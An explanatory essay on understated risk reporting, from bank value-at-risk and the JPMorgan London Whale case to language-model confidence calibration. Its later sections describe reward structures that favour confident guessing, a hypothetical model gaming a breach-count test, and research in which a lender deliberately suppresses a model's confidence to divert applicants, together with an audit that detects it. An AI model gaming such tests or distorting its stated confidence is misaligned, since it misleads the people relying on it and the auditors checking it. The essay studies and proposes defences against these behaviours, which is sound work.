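A bank that reports its own trading risk can benefit from reporting a lower figure, which can reduce the capital it has to hold and let its traders take larger positions. The faults in California's reserve calculation brought no obvious benefit to the people who made them.

Banks usually report risk as *value at risk* (VaR), a quantile that gives the loss a portfolio is forecast to exceed with a small stated probability. If a bank reports a one-day 99 percent VaR of $100 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. When daily results are normally distributed around zero, the 99 percent VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, so halving the standard deviation halves the VaR and leaves the forecast average at zero.

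Banks set VaR limits for their trading units, and a unit that goes over its limit is supposed to cut its positions. If a new model halves the reported VaR, a unit that was exactly at its limit can double its positions. Regulators also use VaR to decide how much capital a bank needs, meaning money from its shareholders that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international standards. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) explain in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that those standards long set capital for trading risk at three or more times the ten-day VaR. A bank that reported $10 million less VaR therefore needed at least $30 million less capital.

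### A new model at JPMorgan

In January 2012, a portfolio run from London pushed one unit of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, over its VaR limit. The fullest public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), named after the trader newspapers called the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) summarises the case from that investigation and the bank's own.

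The unit, the Chief Investment Office, invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. In December 2011 senior executives told the unit to shrink this portfolio because new rules would require the bank to hold more capital against it. The traders also had to limit the cost of selling, and they proposed buying some derivatives while selling others, but the portfolio grew.

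The unit exceeded its own VaR limit on four consecutive days in January, and also the higher limit for the whole bank. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, which roughly halved the reported figure on the same positions. By the end of March the portfolio's net size had tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The unit's head ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March, after they breached a different limit, but losses kept growing as the bank sold the positions, reaching at least $6.2 billion by December.

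The bank's disclosures show how much the new model lowered reported risk. In April, the bank reported that the unit's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million. In May, after going back to the old model, it reported an average of $129 million for the same quarter.

An arithmetic error caused part of the difference. The bank's internal task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the new model through spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, the correct result is 0.2/2.0, or 10 percent, but the spreadsheet would give 0.2/4.0, or 5 percent. This halved every change and the volatility estimated from those changes. The task force could not say how much of the fall in VaR this explained, partly because it did not know whether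 the error affected every instrument.

An internal review group had approved the model. The task force found some evidence that the group sped up its work under pressure from the unit, and thought this might have made the group more willing to overlook operational flaws.

A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. The bank had responded to the January breach by temporarily raising its overall limit, and Zeissler and colleagues report that the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk measures that quarter. VaR also covers only a single day, and the final loss, about 48 times the higher of the two first-quarter figures, built up over months as other investors learned what JPMorgan held and traded against it.

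### Error, motive and intent

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that staff expected the new model to lower the unit's VaR and pressed for its approval while the unit was over its limit. Nobody has shown that anyone planted the faulty formula. An honest mistake could have survived because people rarely recheck a result they were hoping for.

The bank says work on the model began in 2011, before the breach, because staff believed the old one overstated risk. When it announced the losses in May 2012, it called the new model inadequate. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the unit's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter poor. JPMorgan denied that it should have told investors sooner. In a letter to the US securities regulator, quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, the bank's former finance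 chief called the new model an "interim change" that the bank had reversed before filing its quarterly report.

The evidence of deliberate misreporting is stronger for the value of the positions than for their VaR. Dealers quote a lower price for buying a derivative and a higher one for selling it, and many firms value their holdings at the midpoint. Zeissler and colleagues write that from January the traders instead used whichever end of the range made their losses look smaller. After the task force found evidence that the traders had not valued the positions in good faith, the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. US prosecutors charged two of them over the valuations in 2013 and dropped the charges in 2017.

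Those valuations also affect the test of VaR, which compares VaR with each day's recorded profit or loss. A trader who shades the prices can record a loss smaller than VaR when the true loss exceeded it, whereas weather forecasters cannot change the temperature readings used to check their forecasts.

### Breaches after a fall in equity

Begley and colleagues studied whether large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada reported too little risk when they were short of capital. They counted *breaches*, the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeded its reported VaR, in 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013.

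A count of breaches suits this question because it does not depend on how risky a bank is. A cautious bank and a reckless one should both exceed an accurate 99 percent VaR on one day in 100, which is 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. The average was 0.54, so the banks did not report too little risk overall. But the average hides large changes over time:

| Period | Average breaches per bank per quarter |
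|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Accurate 99 percent VaR | 0.63 |

Reported VaR was too high in the calm years and too low in the financial crisis. This pattern could arise even if banks reported honestly, because many VaR models estimate volatility from the past year or more and so lag when markets suddenly become more volatile. If results were normally distributed, volatility only 18 percent above the models' estimates would produce the crisis average.

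The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself over time, after removing effects shared by all the banks in each quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter, about twice the overall average. The relationship was stronger for banks with larger trading operations, for banks whose shares had just done badly, and when the whole financial system was under stress. These results fit the idea that banks report less risk when raising capital would be expensive.

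The results could also have another explanation, which is that a bank badly prepared for the crisis might have lost equity and had a poor VaR model for the same reason. Begley and colleagues reply that these were sophisticated banks that updated their models often, and that the result held after they accounted for exposure to mortgage securities and the wider market. The argument from sophistication is weak, because JPMorgan was also a sophisticated bank and it ran its VaR model on spreadsheets.

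Their stronger evidence comes from a jump in the penalty schedule. Supervisors raise a bank's capital requirement once it has had five breaches in a year. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid the next one, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. If bad modelling were the cause, models would have to get sharply worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, which seems unlikely. Breaches do come in clusters, though, so a bank that has just had its fifth may be in the middle of a cluster. The threshold result makes the incentive explanation more likely than the equity result does alone, but neither can show that a particular bank understated its risk on purpose.

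### Choosing among defensible methods

Banks can also lower their VaR through their choice of method, as inventory managers can with safety stock. Under *historical simulation*, the software applies the price changes of each past day to today's portfolio and reads VaR from the list of gains and losses. The result depends heavily on which past days the bank includes. Suppose the portfolio's daily results would have had a standard deviation of $1 million in a calm year and $3 million in the turbulent year before it. The 99 percent VaR is $2.3 million if the bank uses only the calm year and about $6.2 million if it uses both. A risk manager could argue for the short window because it reflects current markets, or for the long one because it includes a crisis.

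*Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) uses hand-collected data on banks' modelling choices. Reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the amount of past data, and the *holding period* (the length of time over which the model forecasts losses). Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a more lenient simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator but had higher actual risk.

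That last finding matters because, if the other banks had been overstating their risk, the lenient method would have given lower figures without any extra danger. Begley and colleagues found a related sign in their own data, where a bank's VaR responded less to recent market volatility when its equity was low. Neither result rules out an innocent explanation, such as weaker banks having less money to spend on risk modelling.

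### How the Basel backtest works

The main protection against low VaR figures is a *backtest*, a comparison of past forecasts with what happened. The international version dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996). The current one, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, counts breaches of a one-day 99 percent VaR over the last 250 trading days:

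| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The fifth breach adds 0.20 to the multiplier, and the sixth adds only 0.06. Begley and colleagues used a similar jump under the older schedule. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model.

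A bank must count breaches in two ways and use the higher total. One count uses the actual profit or loss, and the other uses a hypothetical one, calculated as if the bank had kept the previous evening's positions all day. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* explains that trading during the day can cause a loss the model was never meant to predict, while fees from customers can hide a loss it should have predicted. A day with missing data counts as a breach, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out the figures for a bad day.

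The committee admits that no such count can catch every bad model without also raising false alarms about many good ones. It prefers a clear but imperfect rule to one that relies only on supervisors' judgement or gives banks no incentive at all. How imperfect the rule is depends on the size of the understatement. The next table assumes independent, normally distributed daily results:

| Reported VaR as a share of the true figure | Average breaches in 250 days | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red | Average capital charge, honest bank = 100 |
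|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% | 100 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 52% | 46% | 2% | 96 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 10% | 63% | 26% | 96 |
| 50% | 31 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% | 66 |

A bank that understates its VaR by 10 percent is slightly more likely than not to stay in the green zone. A supervisor would need about 1,400 trading days, or more than five years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that understatement while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A test that uses the size of every gain and loss, like the one described earlier for the depots, would need about 350 days.

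The last column is the reported risk times the average multiplier resulting from the breaches. Capital is now set using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and the column assumes that the bank understates this measure in the same proportion. At every level of understatement in the table, the bank has a lower charge than an honest one, even after the penalty. The highest multiplier is only a third above the lowest, so a bank that reports less than 75 percent of its true risk saves capital even in the red zone. The saving also comes before the penalty, and raising capital may be easier by the time the penalty applies. Like the depot manager's scoring rule, the multiplier penalizes understatement too little relative to the reporter's gain, so the real deterrent to a large understatement is the threat of the bank losing permission to use its model.

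In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2021) reaches a similar view of the penalties, using a theoretical model and data on 19 banks from 2002 to 2016. Banks were somewhat more likely to report switching to a model that raised their capital requirement, but the effect was small and the new models later performed worse. After a 2013 change in US rules meant to capture market risk better, US banks reported less risk and had more breaches.

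The newest Basel rules halved both the largest addition to the multiplier, from 1.0 to 0.5, and the basic multiplier, from 3.0 to 1.5. The largest penalty is therefore still a third of the basic charge. Sizova also argues that halving the penalties makes matters worse, but they are about as weak as before relative to the capital a bank can save by understating its risk.

### Tests for each trading desk

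A count of breaches across the whole bank can miss a fault in one unit, because gains elsewhere may offset that unit's losses. The current Basel standards therefore also require tests of each trading desk. If a desk has more than 12 breaches of its 99 percent VaR in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5 percent VaR, the bank must calculate the desk's capital with the regulators' standard formula, which usually leaves the bank much less discretion. These standards bind a bank only once its country adopts them.

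A second desk test checks whether the risk model leaves out something important. Each day the bank calculates the desk's hypothetical profit or loss twice, once with the pricing system that produces its accounts and once with the risk model's simpler one. It then compares 250 days of results. The desk is in the green zone if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and their cumulative distributions differ by less than 9 percentage points at every level of profit or loss. A correlation below 0.70, or a gap above 12 points, puts the desk on the standard formula.

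JPMorgan's spreadsheet error might have passed this second test, because the error shrank the past changes used to estimate volatility, while the test uses each day's actual market changes. Counting breaches would have revealed the error eventually. With VaR at half its true level, a desk has a breach about every eight trading days and would need around five months to reach the 13 that disqualify it, but JPMorgan's traders used the new model for less than eight weeks before their manager stopped them.

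### Reviewing a model because reported risk has fallen

A regulator can act sooner by checking changes in reported risk instead of waiting for losses. The Senate subcommittee recommended that banks tell regulators about any new model that substantially lowers reported risk or required capital, and that regulators investigate whether someone has manipulated the model. The subcommittee had found that JPMorgan's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, failed to question the new VaR model. US rules already required banks to report model changes that would materially alter their capital, so the recommendation mainly added the investigation.

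This kind of review can be done without new outcomes. The reviewer runs the old and new models on the same positions and market data, then changes one assumption at a time to find what causes the difference. At JPMorgan, the two models' risk figures would have differed by about half on the first day, and recalculating a few of the rate changes by hand would have exposed the faulty formula. The reviewer can also backtest both models on the previous year. The Basel standards already require a one-year backtest report before a supervisor approves a model, whether or not the model lowers reported risk.

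A lower figure may be right if the old model overstated risk, as JPMorgan's staff believed theirs did. A bank that has to defend every reduction but no increase may keep an overly cautious model to avoid the trouble. That drawback seems acceptable if the review is quick and justified reductions can pass. A bank could also easily avoid triggering the review. Ten successive changes that each lower VaR by 7 percent would roughly halve it without any single change looking substantial. A regulator could prevent this by keeping an unchanged reference model and measuring every new version against it, as ECMWF does with its fixed reconstruction of past weather.

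### When no person reports the number

The people who choose an AI model to forecast demand or grade loan applications may gain from a low reported variance, even though the model itself has no financial stake. For example, fewer cases may then go to paid reviewers. They can get a low variance by choosing among defensible methods, as Merrouche and colleagues describe. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model whose reported standard deviations are right on average but vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The lowest of the ten will be about 15 percent too low on average. Software that automatically picks the version with the fewest referrals would make the same choice, even if nobody intended to understate the uncertainty.

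The review triggered by a fall in reported risk therefore needs little change to work for AI models. Before a new version makes any decisions, an auditor can run it and the old version on the same cases and compare their reported variances. Motive is harder to investigate. Begley and colleagues could partly separate incentives from bad modelling because each bank's need for capital changed over time. An auditor of an AI vendor might compare coverage for customers who pay per automated decision with coverage for those who pay a flat fee.

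Penalties carry over less well to models. A fine may change what a vendor does, but it won't change a model's output until someone retrains or replaces the model. Training a model on the breach count would be a mistake. The model could pass a 99 percent test by reporting an enormous VaR on 245 days and a VaR of zero on the other five. About half of those five days would bring losses, which gives the expected two or three breaches a year. A risk manager would struggle to explain those five days to a supervisor, but a training procedure that rewarded only the count would not penalize them. Developers can avoid this by training on a proper scoring rule for quantiles and leaving the breach count to the people who test the model.

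## Experiments on AI confidence and on the people who read it

A language model can overstate its confidence even if nobody gains from it, because common training and grading methods reward a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. A model's owner can also distort its confidence on purpose, and researchers have tested a way to detect this. Human readers are often the last safeguard, but in experiments most failed to notice when the stated confidence was wrong.

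### How training and grading reward guessing

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Developers grade its predictions with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so this stage favours accurate probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) say this is why models are often well calibrated after this stage. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage and less so after reinforcement learning.

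In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A common reward is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20 percent chance of being right would average 0.2 points from guessing and get none for admitting that it doesn't know, so guessing is always the better choice. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in nine of ten popular tests that developers use to compare models. Those nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

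Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 - *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds *t*. For a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points, which gives the same 9-to-1 ratio as the costs that led to the depots' 90 percent service level. They want the penalty added to established tests, because a few extra tests of honesty would have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing.

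Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, does penalise wrong answers. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer costs nothing. The published scores imply these results for two leading models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
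| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Claude would rank first on a test that counted only right answers, but Gemini overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. Claude's 22 percent does not prove overconfidence. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and about three-quarters of Claude's clearly right or wrong answers were right.

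Models have improved quickly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so the change in the test can't explain the higher scores.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Whether a model declines to answer shows only if its confidence is above or below some level. Software can get a number by asking the model for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) did this with 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

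The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25 percent confidence each time gets 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

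The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so similar scores can come from different levels of self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly. It would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 percent confidence every time, so varying its confidence improved its score by 28 percent. The volunteer answered 70.5 percent correctly and would have scored 0.208 by always stating that figure, so varying the confidence improved the volunteer's score by half. The volunteer was therefore better at recognising doubtful answers, though one person on one test is weak evidence about people in general. The models are also older than those in the October results.

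A constant score can look perfect when judged only on calibration, as the uninformed demand forecaster's distribution did. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this is also true of language models. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and always states 80 percent, a company that reviews answers below a confidence cutoff will review all of them if the cutoff is 85 percent and none if it is 75 percent.

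Small models can be much more poorly calibrated. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma-3-4B answered only 16 percent of a set of ten-option questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.783. If it overstated its confidence throughout, its stated confidence must have averaged about 94 percent. Software with access to a model's internals can instead read the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer. Using that probability reduced the error to 0.497, which is still much too large for the probability to guide decisions.

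The confidence a model reports also depends on how it is asked. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it answered in words, 27 percent when it could abstain and 80 percent when it gave a number. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), researchers asked six models how confident they were that their code for predicting child-welfare risks handled a specified problem. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model chose "N/A" when asked for a percentage but gave a confidence category when asked for one. The two questions also differed in wording, so the answer format may not have caused the difference.

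*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier evaluations, which found that models were systematically overconfident, that wording had large effects, and that no way of asking worked best everywhere. A company could therefore alter how many cases go to review by rewording the question, without changing the model or the threshold. Test results for one wording may not apply to another.

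### Training a model to state its confidence

Rewarding a model only for right answers does not train it to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. Their model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have to be unsure. They then tested it on those questions and on six other sets:

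| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row had a Brier score and a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model with 63 percent accuracy would get by reporting 100 percent confidence in every answer. Its calibration improved on the original task only because it got more answers right, and worsened on other tasks.

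The choice of scoring rule affects whether a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. A model that has a 50 percent chance of being right, and reports 50 percent confidence, earns an average of 0.5 points for the answer and loses 0.25 through the Brier score, which leaves 0.25. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so the honest attempt is better. With the logarithmic score, the honest attempt would lose 0.69 and end up with -0.19, so the deliberate mistake would score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version always gives the highest expected score to the answer most likely to be right, reported with accurate confidence.

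The remaining error of 0.21 on new tasks is large, so a buyer can't assume that calibration learned on one kind of question will carry over to another. Other researchers have tried different rewards. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats confidence as a bet on a diagnosis, with the largest reward when a confident answer is right and the largest penalty when it is wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

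Models' difficulty with stating confidence in numbers may come from their training rather than a fixed limit. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that models could learn to express their uncertainty roughly as faithfully in numbers as in words. "Faithfully" here means matching the model's own uncertainty, which can itself be wrong.

### Lowering confidence to turn people away

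Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker can also distort a model's confidence without reducing its accuracy, and Ledda and colleagues studied further attacks of this kind in 2023. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers the case in which the attacker is the institution that runs the model.

In one example, a lender wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Refusing them openly might lead to a charge of discrimination, so the lender makes its model report low confidence for the group so that the system abstains and sends them to a slow review with demanding paperwork. Some applicants give up, and the regulator sees few refusals.

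An audit of accuracy would miss this distortion. In one experiment, the researchers targeted loan applicants under 35 who had low credit scores and wanted to improve their homes. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6 percent before the distortion and 93.7 percent afterwards.

Their lender is hypothetical, and they created every distortion in their experiments. None of these studies documents a deployed AI system that distorted its uncertainty without being trained or instructed to. The reward is a simpler explanation for the overconfidence that Damani and colleagues measured, and it doesn't require the model to have any aim of its own.

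### Detecting suppressed confidence

Suppressed confidence shows up in a calibration test because the model is right much more often than it claims. Rabanser and colleagues' test works as follows:

1. The auditor collects a *reference dataset* of cases with known answers.
2. The model gives an answer and a confidence score for each case.
3. The auditor groups the cases into bands of similar confidence and compares each band's average score with the share of right answers.
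4. If the gap in any band exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, the model fails.

The distortion at least doubled the average calibration error in all five of their experiments, including these four:

| Data | Share of cases targeted | Average error before | Average error after | Error in the targeted band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Incomes | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
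| Faces | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Everyday images | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |

No single tolerance would work for all these models. The distorted loan model had a smaller average error than the undistorted face model, so the auditor needs to know how well an undistorted model does on the same kind of data. The errors in individual bands are more informative than the average, because a large error that affects few people has little effect on the average.

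A lender may refuse to share its model for such a test. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to one model, so it can't switch to another later. It then proves that this model produced the scores for the reference cases and that the error in every band is within the tolerance. The auditor learns whether the model passed, but nothing about its internal settings.

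The proof would be useless without the calibration test, because a lender can build the distortion into the model. The sealed model would then calculate the distorted scores correctly. The lender also has to prove that its customers' scores come from the sealed model, since it could otherwise show the auditor one model and use another.

For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For the face model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case, so 1,000 cases would require nearly four days and more than a terabyte. Such proofs are practical for a loan model but probably not yet for a leading chatbot, because large language models are far bigger than either of these models.

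### When the reference data miss the affected group

The test can't find a distortion in a group that the reference dataset leaves out. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted group from the data, detection became less reliable in every experiment.

Even a representative dataset may contain few of the people affected. Suppose a group makes up 2.2 percent of applicants, so a sample of 1,000 includes 22 of them. The model reports 60 percent confidence in its answers for this group, but 21 of the 22 are correct. If its confidence were well calibrated, about 13 would be correct. An auditor who examines the group separately will easily see the gap of 35 percentage points. If the same confidence band also includes 44 other people whose scores are well calibrated, the gap across the whole band is only 12 points. Examining groups separately makes such gaps easier to detect,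 but the auditor has to guess which groups to examine, and every additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

If the lender supplies the data, it can leave the group out. An auditor who collects the data independently avoids this but still faces the selective-labels problem, because few of the applicants driven away by the distortion will have the repayment records that could help expose it.

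A model can fail the test without bad intent, since miscalibration can be accidental, and Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as a reason to investigate. A forecaster with bad intent can also pass by using calibrated statements to steer decisions, as the software vendor did by hiding the volatile weeks.

### What people do with a reported width

Many systems show a model's uncertainty to a person, who is supposed to rely on the model less when the uncertainty is high. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 190 participants, who estimated the monthly rents of seven flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each participant made a first estimate, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise the estimate.

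Some participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a distribution around it, which was normal (with a standard deviation of either $80 or $250), skewed, or split into two peaks. Every group saw the same prediction for each flat, so the experiment isolated the effect of the reported uncertainty.

In the 1,330 responses, seeing any distribution brought people's final estimates closer to the model's prediction, by an average of $49 compared with people who saw none. Even the two-peaked distribution, which gave the predicted rent very little probability, had this effect. A rational reader, by contrast, would respond strongly to the distribution's width. If a participant's own estimate had a standard deviation of $300, weighting by precision would give the model 93 percent of the weight when its standard deviation was $80 and 59 percent when it was $250.

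People agreed most closely with the model when they saw the narrow distribution, but the differences among the five groups were not quite statistically significant. With fewer than 40 people in most groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants with a strong background in machine learning did respond to the type of distribution, and agreed most with the model when its distribution was narrow, but there were only 52 of them, so this result needs a larger test. The study measured agreement with the model, which is not the same as accuracy.

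McGrath and colleagues mention a later study by Leffrang and Müller that found the opposite effect. People followed a model's forecasts of hospital beds less when the display made its uncertainty more prominent. A designer therefore can't predict from the numbers alone whether showing uncertainty will make people more cautious.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, changed the stated confidence while keeping the AI's accuracy at 70 percent. In their first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI's average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group:

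| Average stated confidence | Share who judged the calibration correctly | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People responded to the AI's confidence, but most did not realise it was wrong. An error of 10 percentage points in either direction removed about 40 percent or more of the benefit of the AI's help.

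In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of its good advice, so their final results did not improve. A reader warned that an AI is overconfident still doesn't know how far to lower its stated confidence in a given case.

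Confident wording can have a similar effect to a high number. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65 percent of the time. The researchers combined this rate with how often models worded wrong answers confidently, and estimated that people would rely on a wrong, confident answer nearly 10 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 40 percent with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are estimates for older models, not counts of actual mistakes.

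The same study found that bilingual participants relied less on confident wording in German than in English, and more on all kinds of wording in Japanese. An accurate translation of a phrase may therefore convey a different level of confidence to readers.

### Good uncertainty information helps a little

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested whether people make better decisions when they see an AI's well-calibrated uncertainty. In their first experiment, 445 participants predicted outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. They were more accurate with an AI prediction than without one, and slightly more accurate still when they also saw the AI's uncertainty, though this second gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

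Real systems would probably do worse than that result suggests, because the researchers used the correct answers to make sure that the uncertainty estimates were good, which a deployed system can't do for a new case. Even with good estimates, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions. A second experiment with 600 people compared single probabilities with distributions, and also compared two kinds of chart. It found no meaningful difference in accuracy, so better graphics seem unlikely to make up for poor estimates.

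Another option is to show a *prediction set*, such as three possible skin diseases instead of one diagnosis and a score. Hullman and colleagues warn that a method's stated coverage, the percentage of sets that include the right answer, is only an average. A method with 95 percent coverage could include the right disease for 97 percent of most patients but only 77 percent of a group that makes up a tenth of them. The doctor cannot tell from the set whether a patient belongs to that group. Some applied papers wrongly describe such sets as personalised.

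Hullman and colleagues also criticise studies that judge decisions only by whether they turned out right, because this treats all mistakes as equally serious. Li's and Marusich's experiments measured the share of right answers, so they can't show whether people used the uncertainty to avoid the most serious mistakes.

### When exaggerated confidence helped

Accurate confidence does not always lead to the best decisions. In the 2022 paper *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou deliberately overstated the confidence of advice given to participants. The participants answered questions with two options, such as which period a painting came from, then received the advice and could change their answers. The advice averaged earlier participants' answers, as a stand-in for an AI model, and was right about 80 percent of the time.

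The researchers first studied responses to advice and found that people changed their answers only about half the time. They then adjusted the stated confidence to get the best final answers, which mostly meant raising it. In new experiments with US participants, the exaggerated version improved accuracy more than the roughly calibrated one. Among UK participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for photographs of cities.

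Exaggerated confidence can help when the advice is right more often than the reader. Suppose a person is right 65 percent of the time and receives independent advice that is right 80 percent of the time. When the two disagree on a question with two options, the advice is right 68 percent of the time, so persuading the person to follow it more often helps on average. If the person is right 75 percent of the time and the advice only 60 percent, the advice is right in only a third of disagreements, and the same persuasion does harm.

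This doesn't fully explain why overconfidence reduced the gains in Li's experiment. The tasks differed, and Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their adjustment to people's behaviour, while Li and colleagues made the AI overstate its confidence by 10 points on average. Vodrahalli and colleagues also did not test experts or follow people long enough for them to learn that the scores were inflated. They acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. Their result still means that a calibration test alone can't establish whether a display improves decisions.

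### Whether a human reader is a sufficient check

A person who reads one case at a time can't reliably check a model's reported uncertainty, partly because miscalibration takes many cases to detect. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time but reports 80 percent confidence, even a perfectly rational observer would need to see about 140 answers and their outcomes to meet the standard of detection used for the depots. If it reports 75 percent, the observer would need about 610. Li's first group received no feedback on their answers, so many of them had little chance of noticing the miscalibration.

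Workplaces can make this harder. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a reviewer who sees only low-confidence cases never sees the mistakes the model made with high confidence. A log of scores and outcomes can hold thousands of cases, so a simple program could find an error that every reader missed.

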